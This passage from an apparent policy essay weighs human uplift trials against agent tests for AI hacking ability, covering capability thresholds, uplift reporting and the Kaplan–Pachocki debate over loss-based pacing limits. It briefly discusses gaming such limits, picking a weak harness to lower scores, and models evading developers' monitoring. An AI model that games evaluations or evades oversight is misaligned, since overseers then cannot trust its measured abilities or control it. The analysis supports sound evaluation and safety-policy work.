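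A model that can complete tasks 3.3 times as long is not necessarily 3.3 times as capable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. How much the longer tasks help an attacker depends on the bottleneck. Going from one-hour tasks to 3.3-hour tasks may make an attack possible if its hardest step takes an expert two hours, but may change nothing if that step takes 200 hours.

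Eight months is also longer than the lag between leading and open-weight models, which AISI estimated at four to seven months. Even if a trial begins on the day a model is released, anyone might be able to download an equally capable model before the results are available.

Human trials could be quicker. About half of the delay in RAND's trial came after participants finished in January, so researchers could save time by giving developers and governments early results. They could also reuse a comparison group, because people working without AI don't improve when a company releases a new model. Researchers could keep the challenges secret, recruit similar people to work with each new model, and compare them with the original group. This would lose some of the protection of random assignment, because the new recruits might be more skilled.

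Faster tests only partly solve the problem, because models outgrow them. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) described this happening in July, just before a 1 August deadline for new US testing standards.

### Letting agents stand in for people

RAND's retest was fast, which makes agent tests a tempting replacement for human trials. A developer could run agent tests on every new model before release, and again whenever it improved the harness.

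*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that automated tests are repeatable and cover many skills, but don't represent the back-and-forth of real misuse well. Agent tests also don't show how many beginners would give up, believe a false report of success or get stuck after a refusal. They can't measure uplift on their own, because they don't show what people could do without the model. RAND's retest was so informative partly because people had already failed the same challenges.

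If an agent completes a serious attack with instructions that any beginner could write, the developer should add protections without waiting for a human trial. If the agent fails, the developer shouldn't conclude that the model is safe, because a person might supply what the agent lacks, as the penetration testers did in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

This rule would cause some false alarms, since novices can get worse results than a model working alone. A false alarm delays a product or inconveniences customers, but the developer can correct it later, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. Slower human trials could then check whether the agent tests had predicted people's results correctly, and show when a company could safely lift a restriction. This is probably the best use for the studies of people working with AI that Aguirre and colleagues want to make a standard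 part of testing.

### What to test and what to publish

Evaluators should test agents as well as chatbots, with safeguards on and off, against defended and undefended targets. That makes eight combinations, so a trial with 40 novices for each would need 320 people before adding any comparison groups. Evaluators can test most combinations using agents without human participants, and recruit people only for the few where human behaviour is likely to make the biggest difference.

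A capability threshold should depend on test results with safeguards off. Otherwise, a dangerous model with excellent filters might never reach the level at which its developer has to protect it from theft. Tests with safeguards on should be used separately to decide whether the company can release the model, and they are useful only if skilled people try hard to defeat the safeguards. For an open-weight model, the results with safeguards off matter most.

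Defended targets are harder to standardise because the scores depend on the defender. Evaluators could use the same automated defender each time to keep scores comparable, and occasionally bring in a human team to check that the scores are meaningful. They should also keep some undefended targets, because many small companies are undefended. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* similarly calls for testing models in realistic conditions, with the software that attackers would build around them.

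Aguirre and colleagues recommend that governments require developers to report how much uplift their models could provide. They also want standard benchmarks for uplift and a widely accessible database showing how AI misuse correlates with malicious activity. Nobody knows which test scores tend to precede an increase in real attacks. This is one of the largest gaps in the field, and the database could help fill it.

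Compulsory reporting would need a common definition of uplift. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), an earlier RAND paper counted any improvement in people's performance as uplift, while AISI focused on how bad actors might use AI to do real harm. A programmer who writes ordinary code faster has received uplift under RAND's definition but not AISI's.

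Reports should also give success rates with and without AI, since a model that "doubles" success could raise it from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. They should describe the harness too, because it made a large difference in Tang and colleagues' competition, and a company that wanted a low score could choose a poor one.

### Kaplan's case against relying on one number

A related debate among AI developers shows what can go wrong with a single measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

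In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published the company's loss figures. He is mainly concerned with AI that improves itself without human oversight, rather than with hacking. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

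First, loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve problems. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese summary of the essay, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

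Kaplan also warns that a company could easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways people didn't intend. He proposes also tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

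In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe an extreme way to game such a limit. A company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then catch up quickly once it ended or have those methods stolen. They still support the proposal because an imperfect limit could slow development and companies could improve it later.

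Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work of building new models and people's ability to monitor those models deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

Hacking thresholds have the same weakness. A limit on loss could miss a large improvement in hacking, because reinforcement learning can improve many of the skills an agent needs for a long attack, including writing code. A threshold based only on CTF scores could also miss it once models solve every challenge. Kaplan's proposal to track evasion is the most directly useful here. He is concerned with models evading their developers, but a model that is good at that might also be good at evading a victim's security team.

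### The case against strict thresholds

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it, and a working exploit can persuade a software company that the problem is serious. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) pointed out that harmful and harmless requests often produce similar code or text, so safeguards that block attackers also tend to block defenders.

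Defenders also start with some advantages. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that defenders decide how their networks are built, can monitor them and can design them to survive a break-in. If AI helped both sides equally, restricting it might do more harm than good.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that AI will help attackers and defenders equally. If the best models stay expensive to run, defenders may not be able to afford to check every system they own with them, while an attacker can pick a few. At $100 per system, a company would pay $50,000 to check all 500 of its systems, but an attacker would pay $1,000 to try ten. Software makers can reduce this disadvantage, because fixing a flaw once protects every customer who installs the update. That works much better for popular software than for a small company's own website.

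However, a threshold can require a developer to give defenders access to a model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Organisations with no security staff depend on their suppliers to find and fix flaws, so early access should include those suppliers.

Open-weight models raise a stronger objection. If attackers could get the same help from them a few months later, a developer may reasonably ask why it should give up sales for so short a delay.

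AISI says those months give defenders time to prepare. How much the delay helps depends on how they use it. If owners did nothing, attackers would find the same targets five months later, but if owners fixed 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 59% would still be vulnerable by then. Restrictions therefore need to come with a programme of repairs, and developers should test open-weight models before releasing them.

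Critics can also argue that basic security would prevent more harm than any rule about models. IAPS notes that the attackers in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case used AI to exploit existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that AI did not make strong security controls obsolete. The criminal who got into more than 600 firewalls in early 2026 relied on weak passwords. Most of the NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy results was about basic security.

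This is probably right about most ordinary attacks, but companies have had much of this advice for decades and many still haven't followed it. Zero Energy shows both the value and the limits of basic security. Correcting one misconfiguration might have kept the models out, but even the specialists who built the network missed it.

Governments and companies can restrict models and improve security at the same time. Suppose attackers try 1,200 websites and break into 100. Restrictions that halved the number of attempts would reduce break-ins to 50, as would security improvements that halved the success rate. Doing both would reduce them to 25.
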